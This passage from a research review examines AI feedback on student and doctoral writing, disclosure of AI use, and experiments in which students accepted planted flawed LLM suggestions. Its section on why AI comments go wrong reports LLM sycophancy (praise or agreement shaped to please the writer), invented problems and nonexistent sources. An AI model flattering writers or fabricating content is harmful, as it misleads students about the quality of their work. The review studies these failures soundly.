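- **Students who graduated before 2023.** Researchers could identify which characteristics predict AI use now and see whether earlier students with those characteristics also left for industry. If they did, AI is not the reason.
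- **The names of supervisors.** Comparing students from the same laboratory would remove many of the differences in funding, advice and contacts.

The test on earlier graduates would be the easiest to run because Gross and colleagues already hold records for 2019–2022. Tax records would show employment more reliably than LinkedIn, but not why graduates chose their jobs. Experiments that assign AI at random can test its effect on skill directly, but few would run long enough for researchers to observe careers.

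### Disclosure and university rules

Gross and colleagues searched the full text of nearly all the dissertations and found that fewer than 5% of those filed in 2026 disclosed AI use. Even if every disclosure came from a student whose abstract Pangram flagged, at most 17% of the flagged dissertations would contain one. The real proportion is probably lower, because some students disclose help with code or analysis but write the text themselves.

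Established researchers are no more open about using AI. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) found that about one in twenty recent NBER papers disclosed AI use, whereas Goldsmith-Pinkham detected AI writing in a quarter. Disclosure has been even rarer in journals. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 declared the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had rules on their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. Journal rules are evidently not enough to ensure disclosure when authors expect it to harm them.

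Doctoral students often have no clear rule on using AI in their dissertations. Gross and colleagues looked for AI policies at the 146 universities in their sample with the highest level of research activity, and found few that explicitly addressed dissertation research. A general policy on AI in coursework is a poor substitute because it usually covers exams and assignments that a lecturer sets, while a dissertation is closer to a published work. The library of the City University of New York's Graduate Center, which accepted 291 doctoral dissertations in 2025–26, leaves disclosure of AI use to the conventions of each discipline, according to its *Dissertations and Theses Year-in-Review, 2025–26*. This is reasonable where those conventions are settled, but scholars in most disciplines are still arguing about them.

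Students who follow the rules and disclose their use of AI may still lose an examiner's respect. Wolkovich (2025), in *PhD students are let down by sector's silence on ChatGPT misuse*, describes chairing the defence of a thesis whose preface disclosed AI editing. The university's rules permitted the editing, but Wolkovich regards AI-aided academic writing as a form of plagiarism and left the building "in a daze of mild horror".

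Some departments have begun to write their own AI rules, which a search of university-wide policies could miss. News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026), a blog post by the person who drafted one department's rules, describes what students may do in theses and dissertations. They may not have an LLM write any of the text, compile the bibliography or return a corrected version of a section they paste in. They may use a tool that suggests changes within a sentence if they accept or reject each one. They must report permitted uses under the heading "Declaration of AI Use".

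This policy protects the step where a student decides whether each change is right. But it is hard to enforce, because a student who approved every edit and one who approved none could submit the same corrected paragraph, and Pangram would give both the same label.

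## How good is AI feedback on academic writing, and does it improve the text?

Making students approve each AI edit helps only if they can tell good edits from bad ones, and how many are bad depends on which aspect of the writing the edits address. LLM feedback on grammar and clarity is now nearly as good as teachers' feedback. Studies disagree about how good it is on argument, and teachers still seem better at fitting advice to a discipline and choosing what a student should fix first. Students who use AI usually hand in better texts, but there is little evidence on graduate writers, and in one graduate course AI users scored no higher than other students.

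### AI comments compared with a teacher's

Students do about as well with AI feedback as with human feedback, averaged over many subjects and tasks. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 studies of 4,813 students and found a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in favour of AI that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the data fit anything from a slight advantage for human feedback to a substantial one for AI. Studies of language and writing alone gave a similar result. The findings varied far more between studies than chance would explain, probably in part because AI is much better at some parts of giving feedback than others.

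AI feedback is best on grammar and clarity, where research cited by Tao and colleagues found that LLMs do roughly as well as teachers. *AI-Assisted Academic Writing as Information Literacy* (Pirillo and Mulvey, 2026) examined 53 studies closely and found consistent gains in grammar, fluency and organisation, but mixed results for critical thinking and originality. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so the consistency may partly reflect shared weaknesses. Advice on structure is riskier in genres with their own conventions. In the quiz study, for example, moving the hypothesis after pages of background would have made the proposal worse.

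Early comparisons of more substantial comments tended to favour humans. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with 16 trained educators on 200 school essays. The educators were more accurate, gave clearer directions and focused better on what mattered, although the differences were modest. GPT-3.5 did better only at tying its comments to the marking criteria.

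Dai and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 103 project proposals by postgraduate data science students. Its feedback agreed closely with the instructors' on whether the topic was appropriate, but much less on goals, business benefits, novelty and clarity. However, a human assessor approved 90% of the comments GPT-4 made on points the instructor had not mentioned, so part of the disagreement arose because instructors had left things out.

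Feedback from newer models can match experts' feedback on the substance of a project, at least when the models have the marking criteria. *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education* (Grion, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 47 groups of trainee primary teachers at the University of Padua. Each group received feedback on a teaching project from OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 or two expert teachers. Both models had the lecture slides, the readings, the assignment and a rubric that the students had helped to write. The same two teachers graded all the projects before and after revision, without knowing which feedback each group had received.

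Scores rose in all three conditions, with no significant difference between them, and o4-mini's results were statistically equivalent to the teachers'. The rubric covered how well the project's aims, activities and assessment fitted together, which is closer to judging an argument than to correcting grammar. However, each condition had only 15 or 16 groups, and many revised projects scored near the maximum, which makes differences hard to detect. No group revised without feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the comments.

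How well AI feedback compares with human feedback also depends on who gives the human feedback. In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with nine teaching assistants on 90 short student explanations of computer code. Human raters gave o1's feedback an average of 8.5 out of 10. The assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two of the nine scored higher than o1. Explaining a few lines of code is very different from writing a thesis chapter, but the result suggests that an LLM is more consistent than a typical assistant and worse than an excellent one. When Chen and colleagues had an LLM do the rating, it scored its own feedback higher than the human experts did, which is a reason to give less weight to comparisons judged by an LLM.

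Less is known about how well LLMs comment on a student's use of evidence, and neither Steiss's rubric nor Dai's scored this separately. An LLM can flag a claim that has no citation, but to check whether a cited paper supports a claim, it needs the paper itself. It may also recommend sources that don't exist.

AI feedback is weak at fitting its advice to the student's discipline. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a comparison in which students received comments on their academic writing without knowing who had written them. They rejected more than 40% of the AI's comments and less than 20% of the instructors'. *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026) reports mixed results among computer science students. In one comparison, 61% preferred a small language model's comments, 24% a human's and 15% a larger LLM's. But in a writing course with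 seven students, the instructor came first on every measure. Students liked the small model's clear, direct suggestions, but clarity is easier for them to judge than whether advice suits the field.

### What to fix first

Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, tested whether LLMs change what they comment on as a draft matures, as a good supervisor does. They took one teacher's comments on first-year college essays and had each of six LLMs write one comment on every paragraph the teacher had commented on. The prompt included the whole essay, the assignment, the rubric, the stage of the draft and any earlier feedback. The table shows the share of comments the teacher and Gemini 2 Flash devoted to each purpose, leaving out two rare categories.

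| Purpose of comment | Teacher: first draft | Teacher: revision | Teacher: final | Gemini: first draft | Gemini: revision | Gemini: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the assignment's requirements | 29% | 17% | 7% | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| Ask for more detail | 24% | 8% | 1% | 53% | 65% | 48% |
| Ask for clarification | 8% | 13% | 3% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Point out mistakes | 11% | 24% | 3% | 27% | 12% | 34% |
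| Praise | 27% | 38% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The teacher focused on requirements and ideas in the first draft and on mistakes in the revision, then mostly praised the final draft. Gemini's feedback called for more detail at every stage. The other models focused on different things, but none changed its feedback between drafts as much as the teacher did. Praise made up 42% of the teacher's comments to stronger students and 27% of those to weaker ones, who got more comments about the assignment's requirements.

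One teacher's habits are not a standard for good feedback, and a doctoral student about to submit may find Gemini's comments on mistakes more useful than praise. The six models were small or old by 2026 standards, so the strongest current ones might adapt better. But the prompt stated which draft the models were reading, so missing information cannot explain why they adapted so little.

### Thirteen essays in Estonia

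Most of these comparisons cover only one or two rounds of feedback, whereas students may use a chatbot every week for years. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) followed 283 first-year humanities bachelor's students through 13 assignments in autumn 2025 (*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*). For each assignment, students wrote 300 to 350 words reflecting on a lecture, gave the essay to a chatbot with a standard prompt, and wrote a sentence or two about whether the feedback was useful. They used ChatGPT for 81% of the essays, when its default model was GPT-5 and later GPT-5.1.

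Karjus and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify students' 2,988 appraisals of the feedback. Students found the feedback helpful in 57% of them, had mixed views in 34% and found it unhelpful in 9%. They became less satisfied as the semester went on. The share of appraisals whose main point was that the feedback gave usable suggestions fell from 67% on the first essay to 43% on the last. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or misunderstood the task peaked at 19% on the twelfth essay.

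Karjus and colleagues think students were probably judging the feedback more carefully by the end of the course, but the figures fit other explanations too. Students may have tired of the course, or of hearing similar advice every week. They may also have written fewer of the essays themselves, and so had less use for advice on improving them. The detector Pangram classed 8.5% of the first essays as likely AI-generated and 40% of the last. Pangram does not officially support Estonian, but in a small test it correctly classified all 25 human texts and all 25 AI texts.

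After the fourth essay, a new standard prompt asked for more concrete feedback and for guidance on how to reflect more deeply. The share of feedback coded as highly specific to the essay rose from 2% to 11%, and students were less likely to call feedback generic or repetitive when it was specific. Yet the odds of students calling feedback generic or repetitive were about 2.4 times as high under the new prompt as under the old one, after adjusting for how specific the feedback was and how late in the semester it came. Perhaps a chatbot can refer to a student's own points and still give much the same advice each time.

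How helpful students found the feedback did not predict how deeply they reflected in their next essay. The course gave them little reason to act on the advice, since they did not have to revise and 70% of submissions received full marks. The result is therefore weak evidence about doctoral students who have to defend their next draft to a supervisor.

### Why AI comments go wrong

The complaints in Estonia resemble the failures other researchers describe. Some of these failures should become rarer as models improve, but others arise because the LLM lacks information that a supervisor would have.

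An LLM's comments can ignore a study's context because the model fails to use the information it has or because the student never supplied it. Suppose a student's chapter analyses interviews with 20 nurses and an LLM advises her to recruit 200 for statistical power. If the chapter explains that the study is qualitative, a stronger model should not make that mistake. But if the LLM recommends five more interviews and the hospital has since withdrawn its permission, no model could have known that unless the student mentioned it. The models in the Padua study had all the course materials, and the result suggests that supplying context helps a good deal, although Grion and colleagues did not test the same models without it.

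LLMs also report problems that are not in the draft. In one essay studied by Almousa and colleagues, a student described interests she shared with a relative, mentioning a musical, a television universe and the car journeys on which they learned the songs. The small model Mistral 7B had the whole paragraph but still suggested adding specific details and personal examples. The teacher praised the details and asked what central idea they served.

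Chen and colleagues describe a study of graduate software project reports in which 23.5% of GPT-4's feedback contained such invented content. GPT-5 probably does better, but the Estonian complaints show that misreading still happened in late 2025. Some of those complaints may have been due to missing information rather than misreading, because the standard prompt gave the lecture's title but not its content. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) also reports unnecessary changes to students' writing. Asking for "all the problems with this chapter" may encourage them, since an LLM will usually produce a list even when the chapter has few.

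Long, unranked lists of comments are partly a result of how the tools are designed. A chatbot might list a study's fatal flaw fourteenth and give it the same emphasis as a missing comma. A stronger model could make this worse by finding more to mention. Students can ask for the three most serious problems, but a sensible ranking also depends on how soon the chapter is due. Shorter lists would not solve everything, since more than three-quarters of Mistral 7B's comments on first drafts still asked for more detail when Almousa and colleagues allowed only one comment per paragraph.

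Sycophancy, which is praise or agreement shaped to please the writer, is harder to measure. For example, an LLM might agree with a student who writes that her sample is surely large enough, then criticise the same sample when she asks what an examiner would attack. Some Estonian students found the feedback too friendly, even from GPT-5 models, but their first prompt told the chatbot to start with something positive if possible.

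The amount of praise seems to depend heavily on the system and the instructions. Kaliisa and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which ChatGPT praised English learners' essays more than Chinese teachers did. Gemini 2 Flash, however, gave the American essays no praise. Praise isn't necessarily sycophantic, since the American teacher praised the stronger students more. A better test of sycophancy would submit the same draft with and without the writer's confident opinion of it, and compare the criticisms. Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings, and people often like to hear that they are right, so a more capable model isn't necessarily franker. A student can reduce the risk of flattery by asking for objections and keeping her opinion out of the prompt.

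AI advice may make different writers' styles more alike. Suppose one historian writes long, qualified sentences and another writes short, blunt ones. If an LLM tells both to vary their sentence length and open each paragraph with its main point, their chapters will read more alike. AI advice may also make writers' opinions more alike. Tao and colleagues cite research in which writers using an opinionated LLM shifted their stated views towards the model's.

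The evidence is mixed, though. In one randomised experiment, students with access to AI wrote shorter sentences and used simpler words than students without it, but their essays were no more similar to one another. The experiment tested AI help during writing, and comments on a finished draft could have a different effect. Better models will not necessarily preserve a writer's voice, because an LLM given only one chapter cannot distinguish deliberate oddities from accidental ones. Including samples of the student's earlier writing might help.

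### The case for using it anyway

Without AI comments, flawed as they are, many graduate students would wait several weeks for any feedback. A student with less than an hour of supervision a week can get an LLM's comments on a draft in the morning, revise it, and get comments on the new version that afternoon. Pirillo and Mulvey found that results were best when students received feedback from both AI and instructors, with AI used mostly for grammar and mechanics and instructors commenting on the ideas.

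Feedback from even an old model was better than none. In a trial by Meyer and colleagues (2024), which Chen and colleagues summarise, 459 tenth-grade pupils learning English revised an essay. Those who received comments from GPT-3.5 improved it by 0.19 standard deviations more than those who were only told to revise, and were more motivated to write again.

AI can also catch errors that a human reader misses. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), teaching assistants who saw AI-drafted feedback said it often revealed errors they had overlooked, particularly in long or complex submissions. For 3.9% of submissions, they said they would have given a lower grade after seeing the AI feedback. A thesis chapter is much longer than most coursework, so a tired supervisor may well miss errors in it.

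The case for using LLMs is especially strong for students who write in a second language. Readers may undervalue research when the English is hard to follow, and LLMs are at their best on grammar and phrasing. *Whose ChatGPT?* (2024) analysed 1.14 million pieces of academic writing by 16,791 students at a US college between 2021 and 2024. After LLMs became available, writing quality gradually rose and the gap between students with stronger and weaker language backgrounds narrowed. The gap narrowed more among better-off students, so the tools may not help everyone equally. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed to these trends.

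### Measured gains for graduate writers

The largest gains come from a graduate course on generative AI that Jordan Usdan taught at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2024. The university's teaching centre, the Eberly Center, describes the experiment. The 27 students wrote one policy memo without AI and then a comparable one with it, and Usdan randomised which scenario they received each time. In one scenario, the student played a newspaper editor who had to summarise an article, find other surveys and recommend rules for using ChatGPT, all in two or three pages. The course taught students to write prompts, use AI as an editor and critic, and check its output.

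Average time on the memo fell from 192 minutes to 67, and the average grade rose from a B+ to an A. Native and non-native speakers of English improved by similar amounts, but a class of 27 is too small to detect anything but a large difference. The non-native speakers had started the course with less confidence in their writing, and by the end the two groups' confidence ratings no longer differed significantly.

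AI may not explain all of the gains. The students always wrote the memo with AI second, after practising on another, and they timed themselves. All of them received the instruction, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the tools. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU examines how AI tools are reshaping learning* describes another of the university's courses, in business communication, that may help separate the two. Students there wrote better when they could use AI, but extra teaching about AI brought no further improvement.

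In a study also described by Carnegie Mellon University's Eberly Center, Rebekah Fitzsimmons found no gain from using AI in her own graduate course on policy writing in autumn 2024. On an assignment worth 200 points, the 11 students who chose to use AI averaged 181, the 14 who could have used it but did not averaged 180, and the 47 in sections that prohibited it averaged 183. Students who were allowed to use AI chose whether to do so, so weaker writers could have used it and improved enough to match stronger writers who did not.

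High marks left Fitzsimmons's students little room to improve, but Usdan's students also started with high marks. The two groups also differed in how they used AI. Usdan taught his students to use it for research, summaries and ideas as well as editing, whereas Fitzsimmons's students used it mostly for grammar, structure and formatting, which counted for little of the grade. If that explains the results, students may get big gains in speed and marks only by handing over much of the work the assignment was meant to make them practise.

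Students who use AI while writing a thesis also report benefits. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (Saito, Tajika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 83 MBA students in Japan after examiners had assessed their theses. The most common benefits they reported were clearer argument and structure (82%), better revision (73%) and faster writing (71%). Only 36% of the students invited took part, and the survey recorded their impressions rather than comparing their theses with ones written without AI.

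### A better text or a better writer?

Usdan's students wrote better memos with AI, but they did not write a third memo without it, so nobody knows whether they had become better writers. The Eberly Center acknowledges this limitation.

Meyer and colleagues set their pupils a second essay, on a new topic and without feedback. The pupils who had received AI comments on the first essay did only 0.13 standard deviations better than the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

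The most relevant evidence for graduate students comes from a trial by Kinder and colleagues (2025), which Chen and colleagues also describe. In Germany, 269 trainee teachers at master's level read about a fictional pupil and wrote a paragraph on whether they agreed with a teacher's diagnosis. Half received comments from GPT-4 on their own paragraph, and the rest all received the same expert explanation. On a new case, the GPT-4 group justified their decisions slightly better but were not correct more often.

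## How often do students accept wrong advice, and does having to justify each decision help?

In the most direct test so far, by Tao and colleagues, students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions planted among an LLM's comments on their research proposals. Students who had to write a short reason for each decision accepted 41%, and they were no less willing to accept sound suggestions. Because the researchers made half the advice wrong, neither percentage is a good estimate for ordinary use. The difference between them is better evidence of the effect of giving reasons, because students were randomly assigned to do so.

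### Four sound suggestions and four flawed ones

The experiment took place during a class at a US university, in a data science course taken mainly by master's students and upper-year undergraduates. Students had 20 minutes to take a side in a debate about teaching and propose a data analysis that would test their position. Their drafts averaged 359 words. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each draft, one sound and one flawed on each of four topics. The flaws were the same four kinds as in the comments on the quiz study: a fabricated theory, an irrelevant data source, an invalid inference from the results, and a structure that puts the hypothesis too late for a short proposal.

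One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions and found that all the deliberately flawed ones had the intended flaw, but five of those meant to be sound also had problems.

Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also wrote a reason for each decision.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
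|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65%, or 2.6 of 4 | 41%, or 1.6 of 4 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81%, or 3.2 of 4 | 86%, or 3.4 of 4 |
| Right decisions | 4.6 of 8 | 5.8 of 8 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

On average, writing reasons prevented one bad change per proposal. A student who accepted every suggested change without reading it would have made four right decisions out of eight, only slightly fewer than the students who gave no reasons.

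### More discerning, or just more reluctant?

Having to give reasons might have made students wary of all advice, so that they accepted fewer sound suggestions as well as fewer flawed ones. Tao and colleagues checked this with an interaction test, which they used to see whether the requirement affected acceptance of flawed and sound suggestions differently.

Their model estimated that writing reasons multiplied the odds of accepting a flawed suggestion (the number of acceptances for every rejection) by 0.27 and the odds of accepting a sound one by 1.49. Dividing the first multiplier by the second gives 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.36. The result would be 1 if students had become equally wary of all suggestions, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 1.49 could easily be due to chance, however, so the experiment does not establish that writing reasons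 makes students accept more good advice.

Some of the improvement probably came from students who would otherwise have accepted everything, about 15% of the group. Even if they had all rejected all four flawed suggestions, the acceptance rate would have fallen only from 65% to 50%. The actual rate was 41%, so students who were already choosing between suggestions must also have chosen better.

Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. A third group of 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, much as in commercial tools. In this group, 32% accepted them all, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each one. The researchers had expected a bigger difference. A configuration error prevented students in the third group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so nobody knows how many flawed suggestions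 they would have accepted. The error did not affect their initial choice between all, none and some.

It is less clear why writing reasons worked. Among students who did not accept everything, those who wrote reasons spent a median of about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two minutes for those who did not write reasons. The extra time alone might explain the benefit. Being asked for reasons might also have made students suspect that some of the advice was bad. Tao and colleagues think suspicion alone is an unlikely explanation, because students went on accepting sound suggestions, but suspicion could also have made students read more carefully and so find the real flaws. Adding a group that spent the same time writing about something else would help to separate these explanations.

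### The reasons students wrote

Students often gave poor reasons for accepting flawed suggestions. The most common kind was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other reasons relied on a rule of thumb. One student wrote "Extra evidence always nice" about the fabricated theory, but that rule makes sense only if the evidence exists.

Seven students justified accepting the unsuitable structure by repeating the LLM's claim that it would improve flow or readability. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which tutors and online volunteers followed wrong AI suggestions more often when these came with the AI's written reasoning. A writing tool could hide its reasons until the student has written her own, though this might make sound advice harder to understand.

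Students who rejected a flawed suggestion did not always know what was wrong with it. They did best on the invalid inference, where 22 of the 64 identified the faulty logic. For the irrelevant data, 20 pointed out that the source was outside the proposal's topic or scope. Their objections to the structural change were more mixed, with twelve calling it unnecessary, nine citing the conventions of the genre and eight saying it did not fit the task.

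Fabrication was the hardest flaw for students to identify. Only 14 of the 64 students questioned whether the theory or its references were accurate. Some of them looked for the source, others saw that the claim contradicted what they knew about learning, and a few were just unsure. Another 18 rejected the suggestion only because the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" That student made the right decision for a bad reason, and might well reject a real theory that the proposal ought to discuss. The 41% acceptance rate therefore understates how often students failed to see what was wrong.

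References can also make experts more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who had answered correctly on their own resisted wrong advice from an LLM 92% of the time when they judged that none of the cited sources supported it. When they thought at least one source did, they resisted only 35% of the time.

Specific questions might work better than a general request for reasons. Tao and colleagues recommend telling students what to check and what evidence to look for. For a suggested reference, the form could ask whether the student has opened the source and what the source found. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, which would not answer either question.

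### Cognitive forcing functions

Written justification is a cognitive forcing function, an extra step that makes a person think before accepting a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely assess each recommendation on its merits, because that takes effort. Instead, they decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. If so, adding an explanation may only make the AI look more competent.

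They tested this with 199 online volunteers in the United States. Each volunteer looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to ask for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

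When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, volunteers followed it 64% of the time if the advice appeared at once and 48% of the time with a forcing function. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people who answered the same questions without AI. The forcing function therefore undid a little under half of the harm from the wrong advice. On the full decision, which also included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

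The forcing functions did not improve overall results either. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, volunteers made the best choice 33% of the time with a forcing function and 35% without one, compared with 17% for people working alone. Tao and colleagues' result is more encouraging, because their students rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

Volunteers tended to handle the AI's mistakes better with designs they liked and trusted less, so developers who follow users' ratings might drop the steps that help most. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. For everyone else, the gain was small enough to be chance. Tao and colleagues worry that prior knowledge might matter in a similar way, since students who already know the literature are best placed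 to spot a made-up theory. They could not test this because their data were anonymous and did not measure what students knew beforehand.

The question users have to answer also affects how many errors they miss. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 online participants in the UK and the US five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and others had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. Those who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" question, although participants found "what if" more helpful.

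However, no version differed significantly from a control condition where participants only clicked "Proceed". The statistical model that adjusts for participants' traits also reverses some of the raw results, including which tasks were harder, so the analysis may contain a coding error. Participants could answer the assumptions question by choosing from a list, whereas Tao and colleagues' students had to defend a decision in their own words. That may be why only the students clearly improved, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

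### Would it help with ordinary feedback?

Real AI feedback contains far fewer errors than the planted 50%. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), about 7% of an LLM's comments on statistics exam answers contained a mistake. Advice on a research proposal may be wrong more often, because it depends on context the LLM lacks, but the 7% is useful for a rough calculation.

Suppose a student receives 100 suggestions over several drafts, seven of them flawed. At the rates in the experiment, she would accept 4.6 of the flawed suggestions if she didn't write reasons for her decisions and 2.9 if she did. Writing reasons took the more selective students about 22 seconds longer per suggestion, or 37 minutes for all 100. She would therefore spend roughly 22 minutes for each bad change she avoided. That time is well spent if the change would have led her to use the wrong dataset,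 but not if it concerned a comma. Asking for reasons makes sense only when a suggestion affects the argument, the evidence or the method.

The calculation assumes that students would spot the same share of flaws when flaws are rare. They might not, because someone who has just approved 20 good suggestions may read the next one less carefully. The experiment also lasted only one session, and by the tenth chapter draft a student might be pasting in the same justification every time.

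The stakes were also low, since the activity was anonymous and ungraded and a bad proposal had no consequences. Research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) has found that people over-rely less on AI when they have more to gain from checking. Doctoral students may therefore accept fewer flawed suggestions about their own theses even without writing reasons, which would leave less room for improvement. But as Tao and colleagues point out, students might put more effort into their reasons if these counted towards a grade, and the requirement would then help more.

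The researchers also did not assess whether the revised proposals were better, and they did not test the students later without AI. Rejecting a false theory keeps it out of one proposal, but finding out whether students who have justified their decisions for a term become better at judging advice, or at writing, would require a test without AI.

### What students do outside such experiments

Field evidence also suggests that students have trouble telling wrong answers from right ones. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations from autumn 2023 between 182 students at a US university and ChatGPT (GPT-4). The students could ask the chatbot for help while taking short quizzes in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and economics. The researchers recorded whether its answers were correct and relevant, and whether the students followed them.

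| ChatGPT's answers | Conversations | Student followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Students almost never followed irrelevant answers, partly because many of these contained nothing to follow, such as ChatGPT's reply that it could not see the question. But they followed wrong answers nearly as often as correct and relevant ones, and the eight-point gap could easily be chance. They seem to have found it easier to judge whether an answer was relevant than whether it was true, as did the students who rejected the fabricated theory because it did not fit their argument.

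Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on AI in general. They note that 46 conversations ended in a wrong quiz answer after the student ignored good advice, compared with 13 after the student followed bad advice. But ChatGPT gave good advice much more often, so students had more chances to ignore it. Students ignored good advice and answered wrongly in 22% of the cases where they received it (46 of 212), and followed bad advice and answered wrongly in 23% (13 of 56), so neither mistake was clearly more likely.

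These figures are rough, because GPT-4o did most of the labelling. It agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time on a small sample, but its errors could hide some ability among students to tell right advice from wrong. In 17 of the 30 cases where students followed a wrong answer from the chatbot, they still got the quiz question right, so the mistake may not always have affected the solution.

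Students were more likely to follow ChatGPT when their prompts closely resembled the quiz question and when the conversation was long or complex. Students probably talk for longer when they are stuck and have no answer of their own, so this doesn't show that long conversations cause reliance.

Acceptance also varies with the type of text. In *Navigating AI feedback in translation training* (Chen and Lou, 2026), 78 translation students in China, 23 of them postgraduates, accepted or rejected ChatGPT-3.5's suggestions and gave a reason each time. They accepted 68% overall, most readily for technical and news texts and least readily for literary and tourism texts. Postgraduates were more selective than undergraduates, and nobody accepted everything. Having to write reasons may partly explain this, but the study had no comparison group without that requirement. It also did not count how many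 of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so the 68% is not an over-reliance rate.

Learners have often been more sceptical of older tools. In studies cited in *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026), they adopted only about half of the suggestions from automated writing systems. Some of that caution was sensible, since one such system, Pigai, was right in 59% of its grammar suggestions and 22% of those about which words go together. But knowing that feedback comes from an AI does not necessarily make students more cautious. In Yu's own experiment, 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI feedback on an essay, and those who knew its source made more changes than those who thought a teacher had written it.

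In surveys, about a third of students admit to some uncritical use of AI. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 156 students in Pakistan in which 35% said they accepted AI suggestions on their academic English without evaluating them critically. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), 35% agreed they had relied on an LLM's output without fully understanding it, while 42% strongly disagreed. These figures may be too low, because students who don't notice the errors they accept have little reason to think they were careless.

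Recordings of students at work avoid that problem. Du and Chen (2026), in *Exploring English for academic purposes learners' engagement with ChatGPT-4*, recorded the screens of eight learners at a private language institute in China as they revised their essays. The learners, some at undergraduate level and some at postgraduate level, accepted 246 of 316 suggestions (78%), with individual rates from 64% to 92%. The learner with the highest rate said that all she did was pay for a subscription and click "accept, accept". She called the process meaningless because she expected to make the same mistakes next time.

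## Does working with AI weaken what students can do without it?

Practising with AI can leave students less able to work alone, mainly when the system does the task for them. When it explains the material or shows a good example, they often do better on their own afterwards than students who never had it. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials that tested students without AI. Those who had practised with it scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of these trials used specially adapted tutors, and no published trial seems to have followed graduate students for months and then tested them without AI.

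### Taking the tool away

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group practises with AI and the other without it, and then both take the same test without AI. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference in the scores is probably due to how they practised.

Contractor and Reyes ran such a trial in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use AI, on computers already logged in to ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later they returned for ten more questions and a second essay, both unannounced and without AI.

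On the first test, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher, or about a third of a question out of five. A week later, its lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), and its essays were 0.24 standard deviations better. Both later results were just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These figures compare students who were allowed to use AI with students who were not, but only about 70% of those allowed to use it did. If permission made no difference to the other 30%, the immediate gain among users was about 0.4 standard deviations (0.28 ÷ 0.70). Students in the AI group were also more likely to cheat by looking up answers during the first test, which the researchers estimate could account for about a fifth of the gain. In the second session, no students reported looking up answers and no proctor saw it happen.

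If students who used AI do worse than others without it, they may have learned less rather than lost a skill they already had. A test given minutes after the tool is taken away also measures motivation, since students who have just lost an easy source of answers may not try very hard.

### When AI supplies the answer or the text

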